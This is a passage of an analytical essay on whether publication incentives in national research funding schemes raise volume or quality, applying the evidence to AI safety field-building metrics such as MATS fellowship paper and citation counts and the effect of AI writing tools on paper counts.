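*Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) used records from the journal *Science* to study submissions as well as acceptances. Between 2000 and 2009 the journal received 110,870 research papers and accepted 8,138, or about 7%. The study compared 30 countries, 11 of which introduced a national policy during that decade to reward publication. Some policies paid authors a cash bonus, some tied publication to promotion or salary, and others gave money to institutions.

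For each country and year, they counted submissions and publications by the first author's location. Their model is

ln(expected number of papers) = country effect + year effect + a × ln(research spending) + b × policy,

where policy is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards. The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, and the year effect removes changes common to all of them. The estimated percentage change is then e^b − 1. For submissions under cash bonuses, b is 0.379, which gives an increase of 46%.

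| Incentive | Countries and starting years | Submissions | Publications | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | China 2001, South Korea 2006, Turkey 2008 | +46% | −2% (not significant) | −32% |
| Career rewards | Spain 2001, Germany 2004 | +12% | +34% | +11% (not significant) |
| Money to institutions | New Zealand 2002, Australia 2006, Flanders 2006, Norway 2006, Denmark 2008, Italy 2009 | +24% | +21% (not significant) | −7% (not significant) |

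*Calculated from the coefficients in Franzoni and colleagues. They estimated the columns separately, so the figures do not multiply exactly.*

This is a better test than counting papers, because a national total can grow when an index adds journals or authors switch to easier ones. *Science* published about 800 papers a year throughout the decade, so neither could inflate these figures. Submissions show how often researchers try, and acceptances show how often editors and reviewers think the result is good enough. Suppose a country used to submit 100 papers a year and have 7 accepted. Under the estimates for cash bonuses, it would submit 146 and still have about 7 accepted, so its acceptance rate would fall from 7% to less than 5%. That looks like dilution, because most of the extra submissions are rejected but the successful papers still appear.

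The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the change in publications under cash bonuses runs from −46% to +78%, so publications could have risen as much as submissions did. The fall in acceptance rates is no longer statistically significant once the model accounts for international collaboration and the nationality of the journal's editors. When Franzoni and colleagues also replaced research spending with each country's total number of papers, the increase in submissions under cash bonuses shrank from 46% to 28%, and the increase under career rewards disappeared.

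The starting dates are another problem. Chinese universities had been paying bonuses for about a decade by 2001, and Turkey's research council had paid them since 1993. Australia's 2006 policy is the Research Quality Framework, which the government never carried out. South Korea is a better case, because its 2006 bonus of three million won (about US$3,000) was for papers in a few top journals, including *Science*. But China accounts for nine of the 15 country-years with a cash bonus, so anything else that encouraged Chinese scientists to submit more papers would look like an effect of cash.

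The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors?* (2011) concluded that long-term career rewards appear to work better than cash, and gave promotion and tenure in the United States and Canada as its example. But the estimate comes from Germany, which allowed universities to link professors' salaries to performance, and Spain, which created an agency to evaluate candidates for promotion. The Spanish agency is separate from the 1989 supplement. With only two countries, it is hard to rule out other causes of their success. One reader argued in the comments that pressure on researchers might explain both the incentives and the submissions.

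The article also misleadingly described money to institutions as having no effect on success. The estimated increase in publications (21%) is not statistically significant, but it is nearly as large as the increase in submissions (24%), so it gives no reason to think that the extra submissions were much weaker. Across all 11 policies together, publications rose by more (27%) than submissions (22%).

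Data from a single elite journal cannot show what happened to ordinary research. Chinese bonuses for *Science* were far larger than for most journals, so they could attract many hopeful submissions there without changing what researchers sent elsewhere. The papers that *Science* rejected may also have appeared in other good journals and been well cited. And if every country's research improved equally, none would publish more in *Science*, because the journal has a fixed number of places. The records did not identify authors, so Franzoni and colleagues could not tell whether more scientists were submitting or the same ones were submitting more often.

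### Performance-based funding in 31 countries

Checchi, Malgarini and Sarlo (2019), in *Do performance-based research funding systems affect research production and impact?*, studied countries' whole output in Scopus from 1996 to 2016. They used a difference-in-differences design to compare countries that adopted performance-based funding with countries that had not. Like Tonta's model for Turkey, their main model for volume allows for an immediate jump and a change in trend after the policy begins, but theirs estimates both as percentages.

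Publications rose by about 19% at first, and the effect then shrank by about 1.2 percentage points a year. At that rate it would take about 16 years to disappear, although Checchi and colleagues describe it as fading after a few years. The increase is uncertain because the model assumes that output in all countries would otherwise have followed a common steady trend. When they allowed for a separate effect in each year, the estimate fell to about 14% and was no longer statistically significant.

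They measured impact in two ways. The first was the share of a country's papers in the top tenth of journals, which depends on citations to the journals rather than to the papers themselves. That share rose by 0.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The second was the field-normalised citation score, which rose by 0.04 or 0.05 depending on the model. The larger estimate is only weakly significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to +0.10.

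The share of papers in top journals stayed about the same, but average citation impact may have risen slightly, and a large fall is unlikely. Some summaries of the result as higher quantity and unchanged quality are therefore too simple. If volume did rise, total impact almost certainly rose too.

Most of these systems did not pay by publication count. Of the 31 countries, 11 had no performance-based research funding, three had only limited versions, seven used peer review, and ten used formulas that included publications. According to *Performance-based research funding* (Banal-Estañol, Jofre-Bonet and colleagues, 2023), Flanders and Sweden also counted citations, the Czech Republic and Poland considered journals' impact factors, and several countries included doctorates, patents or outside income. None of the ten seems to have paid a flat rate for papers alone, the way South Africa does.

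Checchi and colleagues' classification of some countries is also doubtful. They put Australia in the peer-review group from 2002, although part of its funding depended on publication counts until 2016. They treat Spain as having no performance-based funding because its supplement goes to individuals. If the supplement raised Spanish output, it would therefore make the effect of other countries' systems look smaller. The sample does not include South Africa, China or Turkey.

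Peer-review systems raised volume by an estimated 17% or so on average, compared with about 8% for formulas. Checchi and colleagues had expected the reverse, because researchers can easily see how to raise a publication count. The difference is too uncertain to show that peer review encourages more papers, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that counting is the main cause of rising volume.

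The results also varied by field. Under funding formulas, the share of medical papers in top journals rose by 2.5 percentage points, and citation scores initially rose by about 0.10 in agriculture and 0.14 in the social sciences. These gains are encouraging, but with six fields, several types of funding system and three outcomes, a few results would look significant by chance.

### Assessment by peer review in Britain and Italy

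British research assessment provides a contrast because it limits how much a university can gain from volume. For the Research Excellence Framework (REF) of 2014, universities chose which staff to include and usually submitted up to four works for each, so a fifth paper by the same person helped only if it was better than one of the other four. Expert panels graded the works from one to four stars, and only work in the top two grades earned funding.

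Banal-Estañol and colleagues studied economics and business research at 81 British universities. For each university, they built a synthetic control, a combination of American universities weighted to closely match its results from 2001 to 2008. Suppose a British university published 50 papers a year in that period, while American universities A and B published 40 and 65. A mix of 60% A and 40% B also gives 50. If A publishes 50 papers in 2014 and B publishes 80, the same mix gives 62. If the British university publishes 75 that year, the estimated effect is the difference, 13 papers.

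From 2009 to 2014, the average British university published about 41 more papers in total than its synthetic control, mostly in the last three years. It published fewer papers in leading journals than the control in 2011, but about 4 more in 2013 and 8 more in 2014. Over the whole period, the increase in these papers was not statistically significant. Universities published more because they had more authors; the number of papers per author did not change significantly, either overall or in leading journals.

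British universities therefore published more under a system that did not pay for each paper, largely by hiring more staff. A government that only counted papers could mistake this larger workforce for greater productivity. The gains in leading journals were concentrated in the Russell Group of research-intensive universities, which each published about 39 more papers in those journals. Other universities had no significant increase.

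The study measures only the effect of replacing an older peer-review exercise with the REF, which rewarded top grades more heavily, so it cannot show what British research would have been like without any assessment. It covers just two subjects, and other changes may explain part of the result. For example, England raised its limit on tuition fees to £9,000 in 2012, which may have helped business schools hire more staff.

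Italy adopted a similar kind of assessment much later. In *The effect of research evaluation exercises on research output*, Bratti, Cicero and colleagues compared Italy with the United Kingdom from 2000 to 2015. They reversed the usual design by using the United Kingdom, which always had assessment, as the comparison group. If assessment works, Italy should catch up with the United Kingdom after adopting it.

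Neither the number of Italian papers nor the share that were among the most cited rose significantly. The share with at least one citation rose only under the second research assessment. The first had required one work for every four researchers and affected less than 2% of university funding. The second required three works from each researcher, and more money came to depend on the results. This suggests that a system has to reach most researchers to have an effect.

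But the British comparison group was changing too. If the REF increased British output, as Banal-Estañol and colleagues found for economics and business, Italian output could have risen without growing faster than British output. Some of the increase in cited papers could also reflect new citing habits instead of better work. Research Professional News' *Study suggests advent of assessment drove “anomalous” national citation patterns* reports evidence that Italian researchers' adaptation to assessment may have caused undesirable behaviour.

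### What country panels can and cannot settle

A country panel, which follows several countries over several years, can separate a policy's effect from lasting national differences and from worldwide changes such as the growth of an index. But it contains far fewer policy changes than papers. Franzoni and colleagues had more than 110,000 submissions but only three countries with new cash bonuses. More submissions from those countries would make the yearly counts more precise but would not help explain why they changed.

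Governments may also introduce these systems while they are expanding research. Checchi and colleagues tried to adjust for spending, researcher numbers and postgraduate degrees, but they lacked some of these data for six countries and had to estimate other missing values. The increase in volume remained significant in the smaller sample, at least for peer-review systems.

Countries adopted their systems in different years, so a standard difference-in-differences model partly uses early adopters as a comparison group for later ones. If the effect in the early adopters is fading, their slower growth makes the later systems look more successful than they are.

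The share of funding that depended on research performance also varied, from 1% in Austria to 27% in the United Kingdom, according to figures that Checchi and colleagues cite. They could not get comparable data for every country, so their model cannot show whether larger payments had larger effects. They also could not separate the effect of assessment from the effect of money, because too few countries had introduced assessment without funding attached.

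Panels are more useful for estimating how large the average effect could be. The estimates by Checchi and colleagues make it unlikely that performance-based funding typically lowers a country's average citation impact by more than about 1% of the world average. Such funding could still do serious harm in one country, or some researchers could do worse while others improve. Finding such harm requires data on individual researchers whom a payment rule treats differently, such as the Turkish coauthors on either side of the 250-lira limit.

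## AI safety: what counts of papers and people can show

Organisations trying to enlarge the field of AI safety mostly support researchers through stipends and grants, not payments per paper, but they do report how many papers and people they have produced. Evidence from the national schemes applies to them only where someone's income, job or reputation depends on those counts. Some evidence suggests that publication records help people win places on training programmes, but it is less clear whether funders reward the programmes for volume.

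### What the field reports

MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with mentors from AI companies, government institutes and non-profits, is one of the best documented programmes. According to its call for applications for summer 2026, 446 fellows had taken part over four years and co-authored more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations. About 80% of alumni worked directly on AI safety or security, and around 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. In another version of the call, the citation count is over 7,800 and the 80% covers only alumni who finished before 2025.

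The Emerging Technology Observatory publishes data on AI research. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023. The yearly number grew by 312% over that period but was only about 2% of all AI research.

Headcounts are rougher than paper counts. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Technical staff doubled to 600, while staff in other roles, such as policy, grew from 100 to 500. Some readers commented that the estimate missed relevant organisations.

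| Figure | Latest value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| MATS fellows | 446 | Volume |
| MATS papers | 150+ | Volume |
| Citations to MATS papers | 7,400+ | Use, but the total also grows with volume |
| MATS h-index | 37 | A mixture of volume and use |
| Alumni working in AI safety | about 80% | Placement |
| Participants' rating of MATS | 9.4 out of 10 | Satisfaction |
| AI safety articles, 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | Volume |
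| Citations per AI safety article | 28 | Use |

*From MATS and ETO.*

None of these figures measures quality directly. Placement is the closest measure of what a training programme is meant to achieve, but it depends on which jobs count as safety work. In an earlier survey, *MATS alumni impact analysis*, three alumni reported working on AI capabilities. One described the job as "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic, which could reasonably count as either safety or capabilities work.

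The placement figure is also hard to reconcile with the headcount. If 80% of all 446 MATS fellows worked in AI safety, they would number about 357, a third of the estimated field. MATS may have trained that share of the field, but the headcount could also be too low, or alumni could be using a broader definition of safety work.

Definitions matter even more for counts of papers. ETO counts any research on making AI systems work as intended with few harmful side effects, including research on bias, explainability and the alignment of AI with human values. Public policy papers and research agendas usually don't qualify. Analysts labelled a sample of articles, which the team used to test rules based on keywords and other clues. ETO kept only rules that were right at least 74% of the time, and a classifier trained on the rules' output sorted the remaining articles. ETO describes its totals as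 estimates.

The totals have changed between editions. In the earlier figures, which covered 2018 to 2023, 30% of the 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, had an American author. ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, lists 11,829. American output was growing, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have increased the American total. The drop almost certainly reflects a change in the data or the classification, so small changes in these counts mean little.

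### Working through MATS's numbers

Dividing 7,400 citations by 150 papers gives about 49 per paper. Both figures are minimums, so the true average could be somewhat higher or lower. There is about one paper for every three fellows, which seems low for a research fellowship, but fellows often write together and many finished recently.

The h-index puts limits on how far a few papers carry the total. An h-index of 37 means that 37 papers have at least 37 citations each and that none of the others has more than 37. If there are 150 papers, the other 113 have at most

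113 × 37 = 4,181 citations

between them. The top 37 papers must therefore have at least 3,219, or 44% of the total. It also follows that at least three quarters of the papers are below the programme's own average of 49.

The real concentration of citations is probably greater. If the other 113 papers average 10 citations, the top 37 have 85% of the total and average 169 each. The h-index doesn't show how much of the total comes from a single paper. It would still be 37 if one paper had 6,068 citations, another 36 had 37 each and the rest had none. MATS could show how concentrated its citations are by publishing the median per paper and the total without its five most-cited papers.

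Some concentration of citations is normal. In ETO's latest data, highly cited articles make up 14% of the articles with an American author but have about 68% of the citations.

Comparing averages is harder. MATS's average of 49 citations is well above the 28 that ETO reported for AI safety articles up to 2023, and close to the 48 for articles with an American author in the newer edition. But MATS takes its total from Google Scholar, which generally finds more citations than other databases, and the papers differ in age and subject. A field-normalised citation score would correct for age and subject if all the citations came from the same database.

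The effect of age is visible within MATS. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, MATS's analysis of its selection process, matches application records to a tracker of alumni publications.

| Cohort | Fellows | With at least one publication | Average citations per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51 | 65% | 44 |
| 6 | 75 | 76% | 35 |
| 7 | 73 | 77% | 16 |
| 8 | 96 | 59% | 7 |
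| 9 | 87 | 14% | 2 |

*Calculated from MATS, combining the two groups in each of cohorts 5 to 8. Fellows who took part more than once appear only in their latest group.*

Cohorts 5 and 6 have a third of the fellows in the table but about 71% of the citations. According to the analysis, the raw rates shouldn't be compared, because fellows in cohort 6 had had about two years to publish and those in cohort 9 about six months. The rates therefore don't show that MATS is getting worse. Pillay's figures for South African medicine had the same problem of unequal time. A fair comparison would give each cohort the same amount of time, for example by counting citations two years after the fellowship ended.

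Even then, the numbers would not show how much of the fellows' work MATS caused. MATS chooses people who seem likely to do good research, and many of them would have published anyway. Suppose 72 of 120 fellows publish within two years, and 60 of those 72 would have done so without the fellowship. The programme can truthfully report 72 published fellows, but only 12 of them published because of it.

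The selection analysis supports this concern. MATS used application data to predict which fellows would publish, with accuracy ranging from 0.72 to 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those results are probably too optimistic, because MATS tested the predictions on the same small groups it had used to make them. But if application data predicts later publication even moderately well, a raw count credits the programme for talent that fellows already had.

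### When the evidence about payment applies

A MATS fellow receives a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 worth of computing regardless of how many papers they write. The payment per paper is therefore zero, so in the earlier example the careful paper is a better choice than the quick one. The direct evidence on cash bonuses from China and Turkey has little bearing on arrangements like this.

An incentive can return indirectly if papers help people win their next position. If one more paper raises the chance of winning a place by d, and the place is worth V, the paper has an expected value of

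b = d × V.

For example, if a paper adds 5 percentage points to an applicant's chance of winning a MATS place, and the applicant values only the $27,000 in stipend and computing, the paper is worth 0.05 × $27,000, or $1,350. That is more than many Chinese universities paid for a paper in an ordinary journal. How much a paper actually improves an applicant's chance is unknown, but competition is intense, with about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for the summer 2026 cohort.

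When MATS reviews applications, it scores each applicant's publication record. This score was the best single predictor of which fellows in cohorts 8 and 9 would publish, and the analysis that found this recommends keeping something similar for the next round. This creates a loop in which MATS selects people who have published, they publish again, and the programme reports their papers to attract the next applicants. Each step is sensible, but an ambitious student could conclude that several quick papers would help them more than one slow one.

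Whether that is right depends on how the score treats quantity, and publications are only part of the process. For applicants in experimental research, the composite score was 50% research skills, 35% technical skills and 15% soft skills. About 600 people reached the final stage, where each mentor's team reviewed and ranked its own applicants. Mentors who know the subject can discount weak papers, much as the factory managers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's account check the quality of piecework.

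Reputation also matters after the fellowship. In MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, 30 of 123 respondents said the programme had strengthened their résumé, 32 said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. Careful work can earn a good reference even when it doesn't show in a publication list, so employers probably don't judge alumni by publication counts alone.

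In the survey, 74% of cohort 6 respondents had published since MATS and 65% had received funding, compared with 36% and 21% in cohort 8. This is weak evidence that publishing helps alumni get funding, because older cohorts had had longer to do both and successful alumni were more likely to respond. A better test would compare alumni of the same cohort who applied to the same funder, and check whether those with more papers were more likely to be funded after controlling for reviewers' scores of the papers' quality.

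Reputation is the most visible incentive for the programmes themselves. MATS includes its paper and citation totals in its calls for applicants, much as the University of Queensland publicised its rank in the Australian formula. It is less clear whether philanthropic funders renew grants based on such totals. If they do, a programme would, like a Norwegian university, have a reason to pass the pressure on to individuals. It could do this without paying them, by favouring projects likely to produce a paper within the fellowship.

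The most relevant national evidence therefore concerns careers, and it is mixed. Promotion rules probably did more than cash to encourage people to buy papers in China and to use predatory journals in Turkey. In Franzoni and colleagues' study, however, career rewards were associated with more papers in *Science*, where editors and referees were strict. The effect of career rewards seems to depend on how carefully someone checks the work. AI safety has an advantage while the field is small enough for many employers to know applicants' work, but that advantage will shrink as the field grows.

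### The case for counting

A new field needs people before it can produce much good research, and a programme that has trained nobody has failed. Counts of papers and people are easy to collect and available immediately, whereas citations take years to accumulate. They also show a funder that a programme can recruit mentors, fill its places and help fellows finish their work.

For beginners, volume and quality may also support each other. Someone writing a first paper learns how to run experiments, respond to criticism and abandon a bad idea, which should improve the second. Norway's experience fits this, since much of its growth came from people who had previously published little, yet average citations held steady. The argument is much weaker for an experienced researcher writing a tenth paper on the same method.

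MATS also reports citations and placements, which are imperfect measures but make it harder to look successful by producing papers that nobody reads. About 64% of the alumni in the survey's breakdown by cohort had published since the programme, and about a third had a paper at a leading conference. The second figure is more informative because those conferences reject most submissions, but it leaves out work that never becomes a conference paper. For example, former fellows co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and a count of papers would miss most of the value of such an organisation.

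Counts are therefore reasonable evidence of capacity in a programme's first years. They are less useful for deciding whether to expand an established programme, which will almost certainly produce more papers if it receives more money. A funder needs to know whether the additional fellows do work as good as the earlier ones did, and whether they would have done it without the funding.

### How AI writing tools weaken the count

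A paper used to be a rough sign of effort because writing one took a long time. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 to examine how this changed after ChatGPT appeared. They trained a detector to distinguish abstracts written before 2023 from versions rewritten by an OpenAI model. They counted authors as adopters from their first abstract that showed signs of AI help, and compared them with similar authors whose abstracts showed none.

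Adopters later posted 36% more papers in the repository for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% more in the one for biology, and 60% more in the one for the social sciences. The increase was largest among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% to 89%, probably because writing in English had taken them the most time. Their higher counts may partly reflect good research that the difficulty of writing in English had held back.

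The study doesn't prove that the tools caused the increase. An author in a productive period writes more abstracts and so has more chances to trigger the detector. The detector also misses people who edit the AI's text heavily. Kusumegi and colleagues left out the core AI fields, so their estimates can't be applied directly to AI safety. But their data end before models could carry out much of the research as well as the writing, so the effect is probably larger now. Even a 36% increase would raise a programme's output from 150 papers to 204.

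Complex prose has also become a worse guide to a paper's quality. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. This doesn't mean that AI-assisted papers are worse on average.

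The earlier example of two papers shows why cheaper writing can strengthen the incentive for volume. The careful paper took 500 hours and the quick one 200. Suppose that each included 100 hours of writing and that AI halves this, so the papers now take 450 and 150 hours. The quick paper becomes the better choice when

(5v + b)/150 > (20v + b)/450,

which simplifies to b > 2.5v, where v is again the value of a citation to the author. The reward needed to make quick papers worthwhile has fallen by half, from 5v. If AI removes the writing time completely, the papers take 400 and 100 hours, and any reward per paper is enough. The reason is that a fixed saving per paper is a larger proportion of a short project. If AI instead cut every part of the research by the same proportion, the threshold would stay at 5v.

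In mathematics, AI can move quickly from helping with the prose to helping with the results. The share of new mathematics papers disclosing AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August (Abrishami, 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

Disclosure of AI use can rise faster than the use itself, because disclosure norms are changing too. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, read all 152 papers posted in two branches of mathematics during one week in September. In 53 of them (35%), the authors reported using AI for the mathematics itself, while 85 (56%) had no statement about AI use. The 53 make up 79% of the 67 papers with a statement, but the rate may be lower among the other 85, because authors who used AI had more to disclose. De Bie asked for the missing statements,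 and several authors promised to add them. The publisher Springer also plans to require such statements by the end of the year.

Authorship is becoming harder to count as well. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) describes a paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous geometry problem, that lists only "OpenAI" as its author. An OpenAI researcher explained that the whole company had achieved the result. Most publishers don't accept AI tools as authors, because a tool cannot take responsibility for the work. It is unclear how Leibel's method, which divides each paper's credit among its authors, would apply to a paper signed by a whole company. The number of papers per researcher was once a sign of how productive people were, but it will increasingly depend on which models they can use.

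### Measures that are harder to inflate

The top 10% share is the easiest improvement. ETO already corrects for age by counting an article as highly cited if it is in the most-cited tenth of AI safety articles from the same year. Dividing each country's highly cited articles by its total articles in ETO's latest data produces a different comparison between countries than average citations do.

| Country | Growth in articles, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Share in the top 10% |
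|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 48.1 | 13.9% |
| China | 365% | 35.5 | 13.5% |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 37.8 | 12.7% |
| Germany | 139% | 32.3 | 10.2% |
| Australia | 177% | 50.9 | 19.4% |
| India | 1,481% | 13.0 | 4.3% |

*Growth and citations from ETO; shares calculated from its article counts.*

Chinese articles average 26% fewer citations than American ones, but almost the same proportion are among the top 10%. This is probably because China's output grew faster, so its articles are newer and have had less time to be cited. Newness can't explain all of India's low average, because its top 10% share is low too. Most of the shares in the table are above 10%, probably because articles that don't record their authors' countries are cited less.

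A programme would need to report the number of top papers per fellow as well as the share, since extra papers outside the top group can lower the share even if the number of top papers stays the same. The figures would also be imprecise for a small group. If 20% of 150 papers are in the top tenth, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 26%. With 30 papers, it runs from about 6% to 34%. AI safety articles average 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, so a safety paper can reach the top tenth of AI research without standing out among safety papers. Attention from any source can also raise a paper's rank, including attention from companies that use the paper mainly to make their models more capable.

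Another option is to count only citations from outside the programme. Internal citations rise automatically with size. Suppose that each paper cites 3% of the programme's earlier papers. With n papers, the number of internal citations is

0.03 × n(n − 1)/2,

or about 335 for 150 papers and 1,345 for 300. Doubling the papers quadruples the internal citations and doubles the average per paper, even if nobody outside has taken more notice. Excluding them is simple in principle, but someone has to decide who counts as an outsider. MATS has more than 100 mentors, many of them at the leading AI companies, and alumni now work across the field. If the programme excluded everyone connected with it, it might remove many of the people best able to judge the work. It would be sensible to publish the total both ways.

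Reviewers could also read a random sample of papers without knowing who wrote them or which programme supported them. This would assess the research itself and could include reports that were never submitted to a journal. Conferences already do something similar on a large scale. ICLR, for example, hides authors' names from its reviewers, and Kusumegi and colleagues used its review scores as a measure of merit because they cover rejected as well as accepted papers. For a training programme, the sample should mix fellows' papers with others on the same topics so that the two groups' scores can be compared.

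Blind review is expensive, and reviewers often disagree. In a small field they may recognise the author from the topic, especially if the paper is already online. If papers are sampled at random, the average score also falls when fellows add minor papers to their good ones. Asking each fellow to submit only their best paper would avoid that and remove any reward for volume, as the British limit of four works per person largely did. It would overstate the quality of each programme's typical work, but it would overstate the comparison group's equally if those papers were chosen in the same way.

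Of these measures, only comparison with rejected applicants addresses what the programme caused. MATS has most of the necessary records. For the summer 2026 cohort, about 480 people reached the final stage but didn't receive an offer, and many probably came close. Researchers could compare the papers, citations and jobs of applicants just above and just below the cutoff over several years.

One cohort would be too small. Suppose 60% of 120 fellows and 50% of 120 near misses publish within two years. The 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference runs from about −3 to +23 percentage points, which includes zero. With three cohorts and the same rates, it runs from about +3 to +17. Mentors' rankings also reflect real differences in ability, so fellows might have done slightly better even without the programme. Choosing at random among applicants whom mentors rank equally would solve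 that problem. Some rejected applicants will join another fellowship, so the comparison would measure what MATS adds to the alternatives, which is more useful to a funder choosing between programmes than a comparison with no training at all.
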